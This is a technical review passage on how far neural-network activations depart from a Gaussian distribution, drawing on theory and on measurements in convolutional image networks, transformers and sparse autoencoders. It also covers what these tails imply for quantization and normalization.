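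The table gives the rates for this mixture, with the spread of the log-normal factor chosen to match the exact kurtosis.

| Network | Kurtosis | Beyond 2σ | Beyond 3σ | Beyond 6σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite width | 3 | 4.55% | 0.27% | 0.0000002% |
| Width 1,000, 10 layers | 3.14 | 4.7% | 0.36% | 0.00001% |
| Width 100, 10 layers | 4.65 | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Width 100, 50 layers | 33 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 0.25% |

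At 2σ, all four rates are within a percentage point of one another. At width 1,000, the rate is a third higher than the Gaussian rate at 3σ and about 60 times as high at 6σ. Most values near 2σ come from networks with a typical σ, but roughly three quarters of the values beyond 6σ come from the 3% of networks whose own σ is at least 20% above the pooled σ. For those networks, 6σ is at most five of their own standard deviations from the mean.

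*Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) also reports that pre-activations in simulations were nearly Gaussian when width greatly exceeded depth and heavy-tailed when the two were similar.

A few networks with a very large σ also raise the average variance above that of a typical network. With width 100 and 50 layers, the median network has only about 30% of the average variance. Standard initialization schemes keep the average variance constant from layer to layer, but activations still shrink in most deep, narrow networks. In *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog distinguish the theoretical variance from the one observed in practice in this way.

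### Attention and residual connections

The output of an attention layer can be non-Gaussian even at infinite width. The layer computes a score for each pair of tokens, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average vectors computed from the tokens. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, show that under the standard scaling the scores stay random however wide the layer is. Given the scores, the output is Gaussian with a variance that depends on them. For example, with four uncorrelated tokens, the variance when the layer attends equally to all four is a quarter of the variance when it attends to only one.

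Earlier proofs obtained a Gaussian by changing the setup. One approach divides the scores by n instead of √n, so that they all go to zero and the layer attends equally to every token. Another lets the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of this computation, go to infinity, whereas practical models use between 1 and 128. A single layer has a limited effect, though, since the variance in the four-token example cannot exceed 1. The tail is heavier than that of a Gaussian with the same overall σ, but it still falls as fast as that of some wider Gaussian.

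Residual connections, which create the residual stream, slow the growth of the tail without stopping it. Li, Nica and Roy, in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, study ReLU networks of this kind as depth and width grow in proportion. They find that the output is approximately

(log-normal number) × (vector of independent Gaussians).

All the outputs share the log-normal number, so if one is unusually large, the others are likely to be large too. If the residual stream and the new layer's output have equal weight, each layer adds 2.25/n to the variance of the logarithm of the squared scale, compared with 5/n in a plain network. When the depth is one tenth of the width, the kurtosis is about 3.8 instead of 4.9.

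These smaller figures apply to what Li and colleagues call a Balanced ResNet, which randomly flips the direction of each neuron's ReLU. In an ordinary residual network, successive layers are correlated, which thickens the tail further, and slightly fewer than half of the neurons are active. Unlike the proof for balanced networks, the proof for ordinary ones relies on a conjecture about these effects, which Li and colleagues support with simulations.

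### Testing the Gaussian hypothesis

Wolinski and Arbel (2025), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, tested how well the Gaussian assumption holds in finite networks. They passed one image through plain 100-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, drawing the weights 10,000 times, and recorded one pre-activation in each layer. They then standardized the values and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and Gaussian cumulative distributions.

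The test rejected the Gaussian at all three widths with ReLU, but only at width 10 with tanh. The ReLU result agrees with the kurtosis formula, which gives about 4.9 at layer 100 for width 1,000 and about 380 for width 100.

Passing this test is weak evidence that the far tail is Gaussian. With 10,000 samples, the test detects gaps of about 0.014 or more. The 10-layer ReLU network of width 1,000 has a gap of only about 0.003, so it would usually pass, even though values beyond 6σ are about 60 times as common as in a Gaussian.

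Wolinski and Arbel also looked for networks whose pre-activations stay Gaussian at any width. If a sum of independent, identically distributed terms is exactly Gaussian, each term must be Gaussian too. They therefore needed a weight distribution and a nonlinearity φ such that weight × φ(X) is Gaussian whenever X is. Gaussian weights would work only if φ(X) had constant magnitude, because multiplying a Gaussian by an independent variable of varying size gives it a heavier tail. They instead used a symmetric Weibull distribution, whose tail falls as exp(−|w|^θ) with θ above 2, and found a matching φ numerically. (Unlike with the tail parameter above, a larger θ here means a lighter tail.) For θ near 2, φ resembles tanh. As θ increases, the weights approach ±1 and φ approaches a straight line.

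At width 10, the pairs with θ of 2.05, 2.5 and 3 passed the standardized test through all 100 layers. Pairs with larger θ drifted away from the Gaussian, especially in narrow networks. The construction assumes that the pre-activations entering each layer are independent, which is generally true only for the second layer. Wolinski and Arbel found cases where dependence between inputs made the next layer non-Gaussian.

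In small convolutional networks that classified images, some of the new functions fitted the training data about as well as ReLU and tanh but were slightly less accurate on new images. The new functions helped more in networks only three neurons wide, where the training loss generally fell faster and further. No single value of θ worked best everywhere. A value of 2.05 did well in the convolutional networks but could fail in narrow, deep ones, and the reverse was true of 10. Wolinski and Arbel conclude that Gaussian pre-activations make a network likely to be trainable but do not predict how well it will generalize. They also cite experiments in which encouraging heavier-tailed pre-activations, such as Laplace ones, gave better results than encouraging Gaussian ones.

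### What training changes

All these results depend on the weights being independent of each other and of the input, and training removes that independence. After processing an input x, one step of gradient descent changes a neuron's weights by −ηδx, where η is the learning rate and δ measures how the error depends on the neuron's pre-activation. If the network then processes the same input again, the weight change shifts the pre-activation by

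−ηδ(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²).

The squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Their sum grows in proportion to n, while a sum of n independent random terms, which partly cancel, grows only like √n. Similar inputs produce a similar shift. The central limit theorem does not apply to this part of the pre-activation, and its distribution depends on the data and on what the neuron has learned.

In one infinite-width limit, called the "lazy" limit, training hardly changes the hidden activations, so activations that start Gaussian would stay Gaussian. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that a network in this limit does not learn new features of its inputs. Researchers found another limit by making the final layer's initial weights smaller, in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width. The other weights then have to change more to compensate, which also changes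 the hidden activations. Activations that were Gaussian at initialization may therefore no longer be Gaussian after training. *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) examines how far activations in trained convolutional networks depart from a Gaussian distribution.

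## Measured tails in convolutional image networks

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The outputs of one kernel form one channel, so each channel has a grid of values for every image. Channels in early layers typically respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers respond to objects or their parts.

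Many of these networks use batch normalization, which subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its σ before the nonlinearity. It estimates both from a small batch of images during training and uses stored averages afterwards. After normalizing, the network applies a learned scale and shift. Just before this step, every channel has a mean near 0 and a σ near 1, so its values are already in units of σ.

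### Values beyond 7σ in every layer

*Filtered Batch Normalization* (Horváth and Al-afandi, 2020) recorded activations at this point in VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The inputs were the 50,000 validation images, which are kept out of training. About 68% of the values lay within 1σ, as in a Gaussian, but every layer had values beyond 7σ. In a layer with 512 channels and 16 × 16 positions, a Gaussian would produce one such value in about three million images, so the chance of seeing at least one in the whole validation set would be under 2%.

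Batch normalization has already divided each channel by its own σ, so differences in scale between channels cannot explain this, and at least some individual channels must have heavy tails.

The largest values, about 140σ, came from the last three layers, which are fully connected (each neuron receives every output of the previous layer). This figure is less certain than the others because the torchvision release of VGG-16 that Horváth and Al-afandi used applies batch normalization only after convolutions, and they do not explain how they standardized the fully connected layers.

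Some measured activations exceeded 40σ in ResNeXt-101 and 15σ in VGG-19 and ResNet-50. In ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-50, which have residual connections, these extreme values recurred at the end of each block of layers. They also appeared in VGG networks without batch normalization, mostly in the middle layers, so batch normalization is not their only cause.

The evidence that the bulk is Gaussian is weaker, since the paper gives no rates at 2σ or 3σ. The 68% of values within 1σ does count against some alternatives, because a Laplace distribution would have 76% in that range and a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom would have 82%. For VGG-19 and ResNet-50, the paper reports only that 98% of values lie within 4σ. A Gaussian has 98% of its values within 2.3σ. If 2% really lay beyond 4σ, that would be about 300 times the Gaussian rate.

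### A channel that responds to masks

Horváth and Al-afandi also picked one channel at random from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Its histogram looked Gaussian apart from a few extreme values. Of the 50,000 images, 51 produced a value above 14σ, and all 51 showed people with masks. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 51 is about the size of one class.

Three channels in VGG-19 gave similar results. The images that produced values beyond 14σ in one channel showed mostly trilobites and isopods, and those in another showed guitars, banjos and other plucked instruments. The third channel responded to both mouflons (wild sheep) and vehicles with large wheels, such as tractors, which are unrelated. The far tail of these channels therefore carries information about rare features of the image. Because the test included only images that had produced extreme values, it does not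 show that every mask produces one.

In a simple model, a channel takes one value when its feature is present and another when it is absent. If the feature is present in a fraction p of cases, the "present" value lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean, so rarer features produce more extreme values.

| How often the feature is present | Distance from the mean | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
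| 1 in 2 | 1σ | −2 |
| 1 in 10 | 3σ | 5.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9σ | 95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31.6σ | 995 |

A real channel also varies when its feature is absent, which raises σ and puts the "present" value fewer standard deviations from the mean. The tail depends on the dataset as well as the network. On close-up photographs of masks, the mask channel's strong responses would be common, its σ would be larger, and its far tail would shrink or disappear.

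Over the whole validation set, the extreme values barely affect σ. With 16 × 16 positions per image, the channel has 12.8 million values. If each of the 51 images contributes one value of 14σ, they account for only 0.08% of the variance. The other values can therefore look Gaussian even when σ is computed from all values, including the extreme ones.

### Leaving extreme values out of the normalization

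Extreme values matter more in a small training batch. With 16 images per batch, about one batch in 61 contains one of the 51 mask images, and that image distorts the mean and σ used to normalize the rest of the batch. Filtered batch normalization computes the mean and σ, excludes values more than T standard deviations from the mean, and recomputes both from the remaining values. The excluded values still go on to the next layer.

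On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the filter raised AlexNet's accuracy from 82% to 84%, averaged over ten runs. On ImageNet, VGG-16 improved from 69% to 73% with T = 2 and to 74% with T = 4.

These gains are weak evidence that far-tail values were the problem. With T = 2, the filter discards 4.55% of the values in a perfectly Gaussian batch and underestimates σ by 12%. The ImageNet runs used batches of 16, and a neuron in a fully connected layer has only one value per image. By the √(n − 1) limit, none of those 16 values can lie more than 3.9σ from their mean, so the filter with T = 4 never removes anything in those layers. The better of the two ImageNet results used T = 4, so it can't be due to filtering the fully connected layers, which had the largest reported activations.

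*On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* uses a normalization layer that makes the activations closer to Gaussian and adds Gaussian noise during training.

### What ReLU does to the tail

Chapman and Farvardin (2024) described convolutional activations differently in *Interpretable Estimation of CNN Deep Feature Density*, which they later revised and renamed *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*. They studied ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette2 (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). They analyzed each channel separately at the end of each major block of layers, pooling its values over all images and positions.

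The network has already applied ReLU at those points, so no value is negative and many are exactly zero. Such values cannot be Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the pre-activations. The table shows how much ReLU alone changes the exceedance rates when the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, with the mean and σ recomputed after ReLU.

| Values | Beyond 2σ | Beyond 3σ | Beyond 6σ |
|---|---|---|---|
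| Gaussian pre-activations | 4.55% | 0.27% | 0.0000002% |
| After ReLU, 50% zeros | 5.9% | 1.6% | 0.005% |
| After ReLU, 91% zeros | 4.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Both levels of sparsity occur in practice. On Imagenette2, about half of the values in ResNet-18's last two blocks were non-zero. In VGG-19, the non-zero share fell from 43% in the first block to 9% in the last.

Chapman and Farvardin avoided part of this problem by treating the zeros separately. They fitted uniform, Gaussian, exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions to the non-zero values, then measured how well each fit matched the same channel on test images. The gamma and Weibull distributions fitted best. The exponential, which is a special case of both, fitted almost as well in the deeper layers, and the Gaussian fitted considerably worse.

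However, the list omits a Gaussian cut off at zero, which is the distribution that Gaussian pre-activations would produce. If ReLU keeps only the top 9% of a Gaussian, what remains falls off almost exponentially, so an exponential would fit well even though the pre-activations were Gaussian. The evidence from ResNet-18 is stronger because the deep-layer histograms fall steeply near zero, as an exponential does, whereas a Gaussian cut in half is flat there.

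### The tail parameter

To measure the tail, Chapman and Farvardin fitted a Weibull distribution to the top 1% of each channel's values. They report a tail parameter θ for each channel and call a layer long-tailed if its median θ is above 1. Every combination of network and dataset had at least one long-tailed layer, but many layers fell below the cut-off. In the intermediate layers, θ rose with depth in every case. In the deepest layer, θ was larger for CIFAR-100 and Imagenette2 than for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

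The cut-off comes from the sub-Weibull family, where θ is 1/2 for a Gaussian tail and 1 for an exponential one. The Weibull formula that Chapman and Farvardin print uses the symbol differently:

share of values above x = exp(−(θx)^k).

Here the exponent k determines how heavy the tail is, and θ only sets the scale. An exponential distribution always has k = 1, but its θ is 2 if its mean is 0.5 and 0.5 if its mean is 2. Applying the cut-offs of 1/2 and 1 to θ would classify the same shape as long-tailed in the first case and sub-Gaussian in the second. The general bound in *Clip Body and Tail Separately* (2024) uses K for the scale and 1/θ for the exponent, so the cut-offs apply to 1/k.

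If the published values are 1/k and only the formula is wrong, the results still hold. If they are the θ in the formula, they measure the size of the activations, and a rise with depth could simply mean that activations get smaller.

Even a correct 1/k depends on sparsity. A fit to the top 1% of an exact Gaussian centred on zero gives about 0.7 instead of 0.5, because the tail has not yet taken its final form there. If ReLU sets 91% of the values to zero and the ranking includes those zeros, the fit gives about 1.5, which counts as long-tailed. Leaving out the zeros gives about 0.75. Chapman and Farvardin found longer tails in VGG-19 than in the ResNets, and VGG-19 was also the sparsest network in most comparisons.

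They also compared the measured θ with the theorem's value of ℓ/2 in layer ℓ, and found that it rose much more slowly. They suggest that training on natural images may shorten the tails, but the slower rise does not show this and is compatible with the theorem. The theorem describes one fixed input over many random draws of the weights, while the measurements cover many images in one trained network. The theorem also concerns the ultimate tail, which in wide networks begins far beyond the top 1%.

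### Large values as detections

Chapman and Farvardin, like Horváth and Al-afandi, interpret large values as strong detections of something in the image. Consistent with this, pairs of channels in the deeper layers of ResNet-18 were nearly independent over their usual range but strongly dependent at extreme values, perhaps because one object can activate several channels at once.

Chapman and Farvardin warn that software which removes outliers to detect unusual inputs may discard the strongest evidence of what an image contains. Filtered batch normalization avoids this risk because it ignores extreme values only when estimating the mean and σ. Neither the mask images nor the dependence between channels shows how much a network's accuracy relies on its extreme values.

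### Fully connected networks before and after training

In fully connected networks, Philipp measured pre-activations, which avoids the direct effect of ReLU on the values. For each neuron in a layer about halfway through the network, he computed the excess kurtosis over the inputs, then averaged it over the layer. Two of his three datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Before training, most architectures had an excess kurtosis very close to zero, more often slightly below it than above. The exceptions did not use layer normalization, and they had clearly heavy tails with ReLU and extremely large kurtosis with a squaring nonlinearity. Squaring makes large values larger at every layer, and without layer normalization the network doesn't bring inputs of different magnitude back to a common scale.

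Philipp also divided the range into intervals and measured how much each neuron's histogram overlapped with a Gaussian one, with 1 being a perfect match. Before training, the near-Gaussian architectures scored above 0.9, and the ReLU networks without layer normalization mostly scored above 0.8 despite their heavy tails. The outermost intervals begin at 1.8σ, so this measure cannot distinguish a value at 2σ from one at 20σ.

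After training, the overlap was much lower, and the architecture no longer predicted it well. Many networks had become very light-tailed, though in a few the kurtosis had risen from near zero to a large value. The two-value model predicts light tails for common features, since its excess kurtosis is negative when the feature is present in 21% to 79% of cases. Neurons that sort images into a few large groups would have such tails, and both image datasets have only ten classes. A network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet benefits more from neurons that detect rare features.

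### Gaussian with outliers, or long-tailed?

The same channel could fit both descriptions, "Gaussian with rare outliers" and "long-tailed", because they are based on different sets of numbers. Horváth and Al-afandi examined values before ReLU, in units of each channel's σ, and looked mainly at the centre and the most extreme values. Chapman and Farvardin examined values after ReLU and fitted the top 1%. They grouped each channel's values into 10,000 quantiles, so their fit cannot resolve anything rarer than one value in 10,000. If each of the 51 mask images produced a single extreme value, those values would make up only four in a million, too few for such a fit to detect.

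The two descriptions imply different distributions of pre-activations between 2σ and 6σ, where neither study reports exceedance rates. If a channel is Gaussian apart from its responses to one rare feature, about 0.27% of its pre-activations should lie beyond 3σ and almost none between 5σ and those responses. If the whole distribution has a heavier tail, the rate at 3σ should be several times higher, and the values should thin out gradually with no gap.

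## Measured tails in language models: the bulk of the distribution

The residual stream of GPT-2 Medium looks Gaussian at first sight. Histograms of its values across all channels and tokens in one text form a bell curve after the first attention layer and at layer 10, with a few isolated values far out on either side. The central limit theorem seems to explain the bell shape, because each value is a sum of contributions from many neurons and attention heads.

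The description "nearly Gaussian with outliers" fits the centre of these histograms better than their flanks. Some flanks fall by a roughly constant factor per step, as an exponential does, whereas a Gaussian falls by a factor that grows with each step.

A logistic distribution has flanks of this kind and is hard to tell from a Gaussian by eye. If both have the same σ, their cumulative distributions never differ by more than 2.3 percentage points, but the logistic has three times as many values beyond 3σ as the Gaussian.

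The logistic distribution and two close relatives most often gave the best fit to residual-stream values in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models. Each fit pooled one layer's values over 200 sentences on one subject with one attribute, such as an angry tone or the Japanese language. There were 120 combinations, from ten subjects and twelve attributes. In three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion weights, the logistic group fitted best in 85% of cases. A Student-t with between 2 and 3.7 degrees of freedom, which has a much heavier tail, fitted best in 7.4%. In three GPT-2 models, such a Student-t fitted best in 37% of cases and the logistic group in about 42%.

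These pools also had small peaks on both sides of the main one, and the values in the last layer of the smallest Pythia model formed two symmetric peaks. A channel whose values cluster around a mean far from zero would add a side peak to the pool.

Mixing zero-mean Gaussians of different widths can produce a logistic, Laplace or Student-t distribution. A logistic distribution can therefore fit a whole layer well even if each channel is exactly Gaussian but the channels differ in scale. A good fit also doesn't establish how often activations exceed 6σ, because the choice of best-fitting distribution depends mostly on the many values near the centre.

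### Counting values beyond 3σ

Counting the values beyond a threshold doesn't require choosing a distribution. Guo, Leng and colleagues (2023) did this in *OliVe* while designing a 4-bit storage format for transformers. They computed σ for each tensor (a block of numbers that a network stores or processes together) and compared BERT with the image network ResNet-18. In most tensors of both networks, fewer than 0.5% of the values lay beyond 3σ, and extremely few lay beyond 6σ. But BERT's largest values, measured in σ, were about ten times as large as ResNet-18's, though none exceeded 325σ.

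A rate below 0.5% beyond 3σ is weaker evidence for a Gaussian bulk than it seems, because outliers inflate σ. In a pool of a million values, one value at 325σ contributes 11% of the variance. If all the others were Gaussian, only 0.15% would lie beyond 3σ, instead of the usual 0.27%.

Guo and colleagues also divided the values of four language models into adjacent pairs and counted separately the pairs with one value beyond 3σ and the pairs with two. The overall rate of values beyond 3σ is half the share of pairs with one plus the share of pairs with two. For the smaller BERT model, it is 0.84%/2 + 0.04%, or 0.46%.

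| Model | Pairs with one value beyond 3σ | Pairs with two | Rate beyond 3σ | Relative to a Gaussian | Pairs with two if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.84% | 0.04% | 0.46% | 1.7 | 0.0021% |
| BERT-large | 0.71% | 0.05% | 0.41% | 1.5 | 0.0016% |
| GPT2-XL | 1.14% | 0.06% | 0.63% | 2.3 | 0.0040% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.64% | 0.03% | 0.35% | 1.3 | 0.0012% |

All four rates are above the Gaussian rate but below the logistic rate of 0.86%. Few papers report such rates, especially for models from 2025 and 2026. Papers on those models mostly report kurtosis, fitted distributions or normality test results.

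At most 0.06% of pairs of neighbouring values contain two outliers, so Guo and colleagues call the outliers extremely dispersed. Their storage format relies on such pairs being rare. However, these pairs are still 15 to 30 times as common as they would be if values were independent. The neighbour of a value beyond 3σ is also beyond 3σ about one time in ten, compared with one in 160 for GPT2-XL and one in 290 for OPT-6.7B under independence.

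This clustering could have two causes. Some tensors may have much higher outlier rates than others, so their outliers are often adjacent. Adjacent numbers in a table of activations also usually belong to the same token, and a token with large values in many channels would produce neighbouring outliers.

### Weights in the same pool

The table probably covers weights as well as activations, because Guo and colleagues write that they collected "all tensors" and their format stores both. If the weights have lighter tails, the true rate for activations is higher than the rate in the table.

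Weights are often close to Gaussian. For each weight matrix in Meta's Llama-2-7B, *WaterSIC* (2026) measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the weights and that of the best-fitting Gaussian. For five of the seven kinds of matrix, the gap is below one percentage point in every layer. The other two, which compute the queries and keys that attention layers compare, have slightly heavier tails. A gap of one percentage point is nearly four times the rate at which a Gaussian exceeds 3σ, so this result does not establish how often the weights exceed 3σ.

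Suppose 0.27% of BERT-base's weights lay beyond 3σ, the same rate as in a Gaussian. To give the observed 0.46% for weights and activations combined, 0.65% of activations would have to lie beyond 3σ if they made up half the pool, or 2.2% if they made up a tenth.

For GPT2-XL, the correction could go the other way. In *Learning from Students*, Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted separate Student-t distributions to the weights and activations of 30 networks. In GPT-2, the weights had the heavier tail, averaging 2.0 degrees of freedom across layers, compared with 7.2 for the activations. In BERT, the activations had the heavier tail, averaging 6.5 degrees of freedom, compared with 13.1 for the weights. The excess in the BERT rows is therefore more likely to come from activations than the excess in the GPT2-XL row is.

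### What the Student-t fits imply

Most of the distributions that Dotzel and colleagues examined had about 5 degrees of freedom, while activations in Llama-2-7B averaged 3.0. The table gives the exceedance rates implied by these fits if the fitted distribution holds throughout the tails.

| Distribution | Example | Beyond 2σ | Beyond 3σ | Beyond 6σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | – | 4.55% | 0.27% | 0.0000002% |
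| Student-t, 7 degrees of freedom | GPT-2 activations | 5.0% | 0.93% | 0.019% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | Most common value | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.057% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Llama-2-7B activations | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.19% |

Student-t fits to Mistral-7B's activations averaged only 1.7 degrees of freedom. A Student-t distribution with 2 or fewer degrees of freedom has no finite variance, so "3σ" is undefined for it. Any finite set of activations has a σ, but under such a distribution it would keep growing as more activations were added.

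The implied rates at 3σ are about two to four times those that Guo and colleagues counted. Part of the difference may come from the weights included in that count and from outliers that inflate σ. For their fits, Dotzel and colleagues ran the models on randomly generated inputs instead of real text, which matters because outliers often occur on particular tokens such as full stops. Their table also gives the same weight and activation figures for BLOOM-560M and Falcon-7B, two unrelated models, which looks like a copying error.

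The improvement over the Gaussian is also often small. For Llama-2-7B activations, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions is only 2.2 percentage points smaller with the Student-t than with the Gaussian. A Student-t fit of this kind is good evidence that the bulk has a sharper peak and fuller flanks than a Gaussian, but the rate it gives at 6σ is an extrapolation.

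### Inputs to a layer and values inside it

The shape also depends on where in the transformer the activations are measured. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) plotted activations from Llama-3-8B at four points in each of three blocks, where a block is an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The text came from C4, a large collection of web pages. The vectors entering the attention and MLP layers looked Gaussian, while the intermediate values inside those layers looked Laplacian. If those shapes held exactly, 0.27% of the inputs and 1.44% of the intermediate values would lie beyond 3σ. However, the comparison is visual, and Liu and colleagues note that some activations are heavy-tailed with outliers.

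Liu and colleagues mention one possible reason for the Laplace shape. Multiplying a vector of independent Gaussians by a matrix of independent Gaussian weights gives a generalized Laplace distribution. But the kurtosis of that distribution is 3 × (1 + 2/n) for a vector of length n. It equals the ordinary Laplace value of 6 only when n is 2, and at Llama-3-8B's width of 4,096 it is 3.0015, very close to the Gaussian value of 3. They acknowledge that real weights and activations are not independent.

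The structure of the layers is a better explanation. Each MLP layer in Llama multiplies two weighted sums together, after passing one of them through a smooth variant of ReLU. Even without the ReLU-like function, the product of two independent Gaussians has a kurtosis of 3 × 3 = 9. In attention layers, the variance of the intermediate values depends on the attention scores, as in the infinite-width theory, so pooling the values mixes Gaussians with different variances.

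Liu and colleagues set the smallest activations to zero so that the computer can skip the weights it would have multiplied by them. Because a Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero, zeroing the smaller half of its values removes only 3.3% of the sum of squares, compared with 7.1% for a Gaussian. Zeroing half of the activations throughout Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.87 to 6.67.

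*Expected Attention* confirms the Gaussian part of this result in three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, and finds that their queries also look roughly Gaussian. A query is a vector that an attention layer computes from one token and compares with the keys of earlier tokens to set how much weight each of those tokens receives. The paper repeats Liu and colleagues' claim that intermediate values are Laplace-shaped but does not retest it.

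Dotzel and colleagues found, by contrast, that queries in the older OPT-125M had a heavy tail, with 3.8 degrees of freedom, while keys were close to Gaussian, with 11.1. The two results do not directly conflict, because the models and inputs differ, but the OPT-125M result is evidence against treating queries as Gaussian in every transformer.

*Expected Attention* uses the Gaussian to predict how much attention future tokens will pay to each stored token, so that the model can discard the least useful ones. The score between a query and a key enters the calculation through its exponential. If the scores are Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the average exponential is

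e^(m + s²/2).

This average depends heavily on the upper tail. With m = 0 and s = 1, it is 1.65 for a Gaussian and 2 for a Laplace distribution. With s = 1.42, it is 2.7 for a Gaussian but infinite for a Laplace distribution. The predictions nevertheless correlated strongly with the actual attention in Llama-3.1-8B. The method only has to rank the stored tokens, so it can still work when the averages are wrong, as long as the errors are similar for all tokens.

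### Before the nonlinearity

Multiplication and nonlinearities do not explain every heavy tail inside a layer. *Sliding Networks* (2026) examines pre-activations in the MLP layers of a trained model of width 768, standardizing each token's 3,072 values separately. In the first block, the excess kurtosis was between 29 and 79 for all sixteen tokens tested, and the distributions were strongly lopsided. These weighted sums were therefore far from Gaussian before the nonlinearity, although the same model's residual stream was approximately Gaussian.

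The first block was not typical. The median excess kurtosis over all blocks was 0.51. A vector of 3,072 independent Gaussian values has an excess kurtosis within about 0.09 of zero two thirds of the time, so 0.51 is still clearly non-Gaussian. A Student-t distribution with the same kurtosis has about 0.55% of its values beyond 3σ, twice the Gaussian rate.

The residual stream can look less Gaussian in normality tests than in histograms. *RDQ* (2026), a paper on quantization, applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and reports that 27 fail at the 5% level, though it also lists six that pass, which would leave only 26 failures. Layer 23, one of those that fail, is visibly non-Gaussian, with two peaks.

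For the other layers, failing the test does not by itself show how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. The smallest gap the test can detect shrinks as the number of values grows, from about 2.1 percentage points for 4,096 values to 0.14 points for a million. A logistic distribution, whose gap is 2.3 points, is barely detectable with 4,096 values. With a million, the test would reject distributions whose bulk is practically indistinguishable from a Gaussian's.

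*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov et al., 2025) pooled activations from across Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that a Laplace distribution fitted them well. This is consistent with Gaussian inputs to individual layers, because activations in different parts of a transformer differ greatly in scale, and a mixture of Gaussians whose variances follow an exponential distribution is exactly a Laplace distribution. After a rotation, which replaces each value with a combination of many others, the pooled activations fitted a Gaussian instead.

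### Tails along other directions

A channel is one direction in the space of activation vectors. Projecting a token's activation vector onto any other direction gives a weighted sum of its channels, and these sums have their own distribution across tokens. A random direction mixes all the channels, so one might expect this distribution to be nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) measured how far the largest of 100,000 samples lay above the mean in ESM3, a model trained on proteins instead of text. For a Gaussian, this distance would be about 4.3σ. Along one random direction, it was 4.5σ in layer 8 but 8.3σ in layer 29. The larger value was typical of layer 29, where the median over 5,000 random directions was 8.0σ.

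The average channel in layer 29 had an excess kurtosis of 1.11, slightly below the logistic distribution's 1.2. The largest of 100,000 draws from a logistic distribution is typically about 6.5σ, so the far tail can be heavier than a modest kurtosis suggests.

The central limit theorem does not apply here because the channels are not independent. The sum of hundreds of independent channels with an excess kurtosis of 1.11 would be almost exactly Gaussian. For nearly every random direction to have a heavy tail, many channels must take extreme values on the same tokens, or most of the variance must lie along a few heavy-tailed directions that every random direction partly includes.

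Elhage and colleagues found that a random rotation brings the kurtosis of a token's vector down to 3, which is compatible with this result. They measured kurtosis across the channels of one token, where rotation spreads a large value in one channel over all of them, whereas Simon and colleagues followed one direction across tokens. If some tokens deviate from the mean several times as much as others, each token can look Gaussian after rotation while every direction has a heavy tail.

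### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

These tails affect sparse autoencoders, which are used to interpret models. Researchers train this second network on a model's activations, hoping that each of its neurons, called features, will respond to one recognizable concept. Many features are dead, meaning they never activate on any input. Simon and colleagues derived how many should be dead before training begins.

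At that point, a feature with weights w has the pre-activation

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ),

where x is a token's activation vector, μ is the average vector and the dot stands for a weighted sum. The first term is the same for every token, and the second varies. Because of the ReLU that follows, a feature with a negative first term activates only if the second is large enough to outweigh it on at least one token. With 100,000 Gaussian samples, the second term reaches about 4.26 of its own standard deviations. A feature whose constant term lies further below zero than that is dead.

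The weights start out random, so the constant terms vary between features and are themselves Gaussian. Their spread depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of channel standard deviations. The predicted share of dead features is

Φ(−C/γ), with C = 4.26,

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below a. As γ grows, the share approaches one half, because the sign of the constant term then decides everything.

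A heavier tail effectively raises C. For γ = 8, about the value in ESM3's layer 24, the formula predicts that 30% of features are dead. If the varying term reaches 8σ instead of 4.26σ, the share falls to 16%. A feature with a constant term of −6σ would be dead if the activations were Gaussian, but it occasionally activates in layer 29. Simon and colleagues observed an effect of this size in ESM3 and a related protein model, where some layers with γ between 5 and 15 had 5–15% fewer dead features than predicted. The error was larger in layers with higher kurtosis.

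Simon and colleagues examined 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. The formula was accurate when the excess kurtosis was below about 0.3, and most of the combinations were that close to Gaussian. The researchers measured kurtosis for each channel across tokens, after subtracting the channel's mean, so a channel stuck at a large, nearly constant value does not raise it. Such a channel would still be an outlier in every token's vector, and it increases γ.

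Heavy tails also make the count of dead features depend more on how much data a researcher tests. Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the largest expected value from 3.7σ to 4.8σ for a Gaussian, but from 5.1σ to 7.6σ for a logistic distribution. A feature that seems dead after 10,000 samples is therefore more likely to activate later in a heavy-tailed layer than one in a Gaussian layer.

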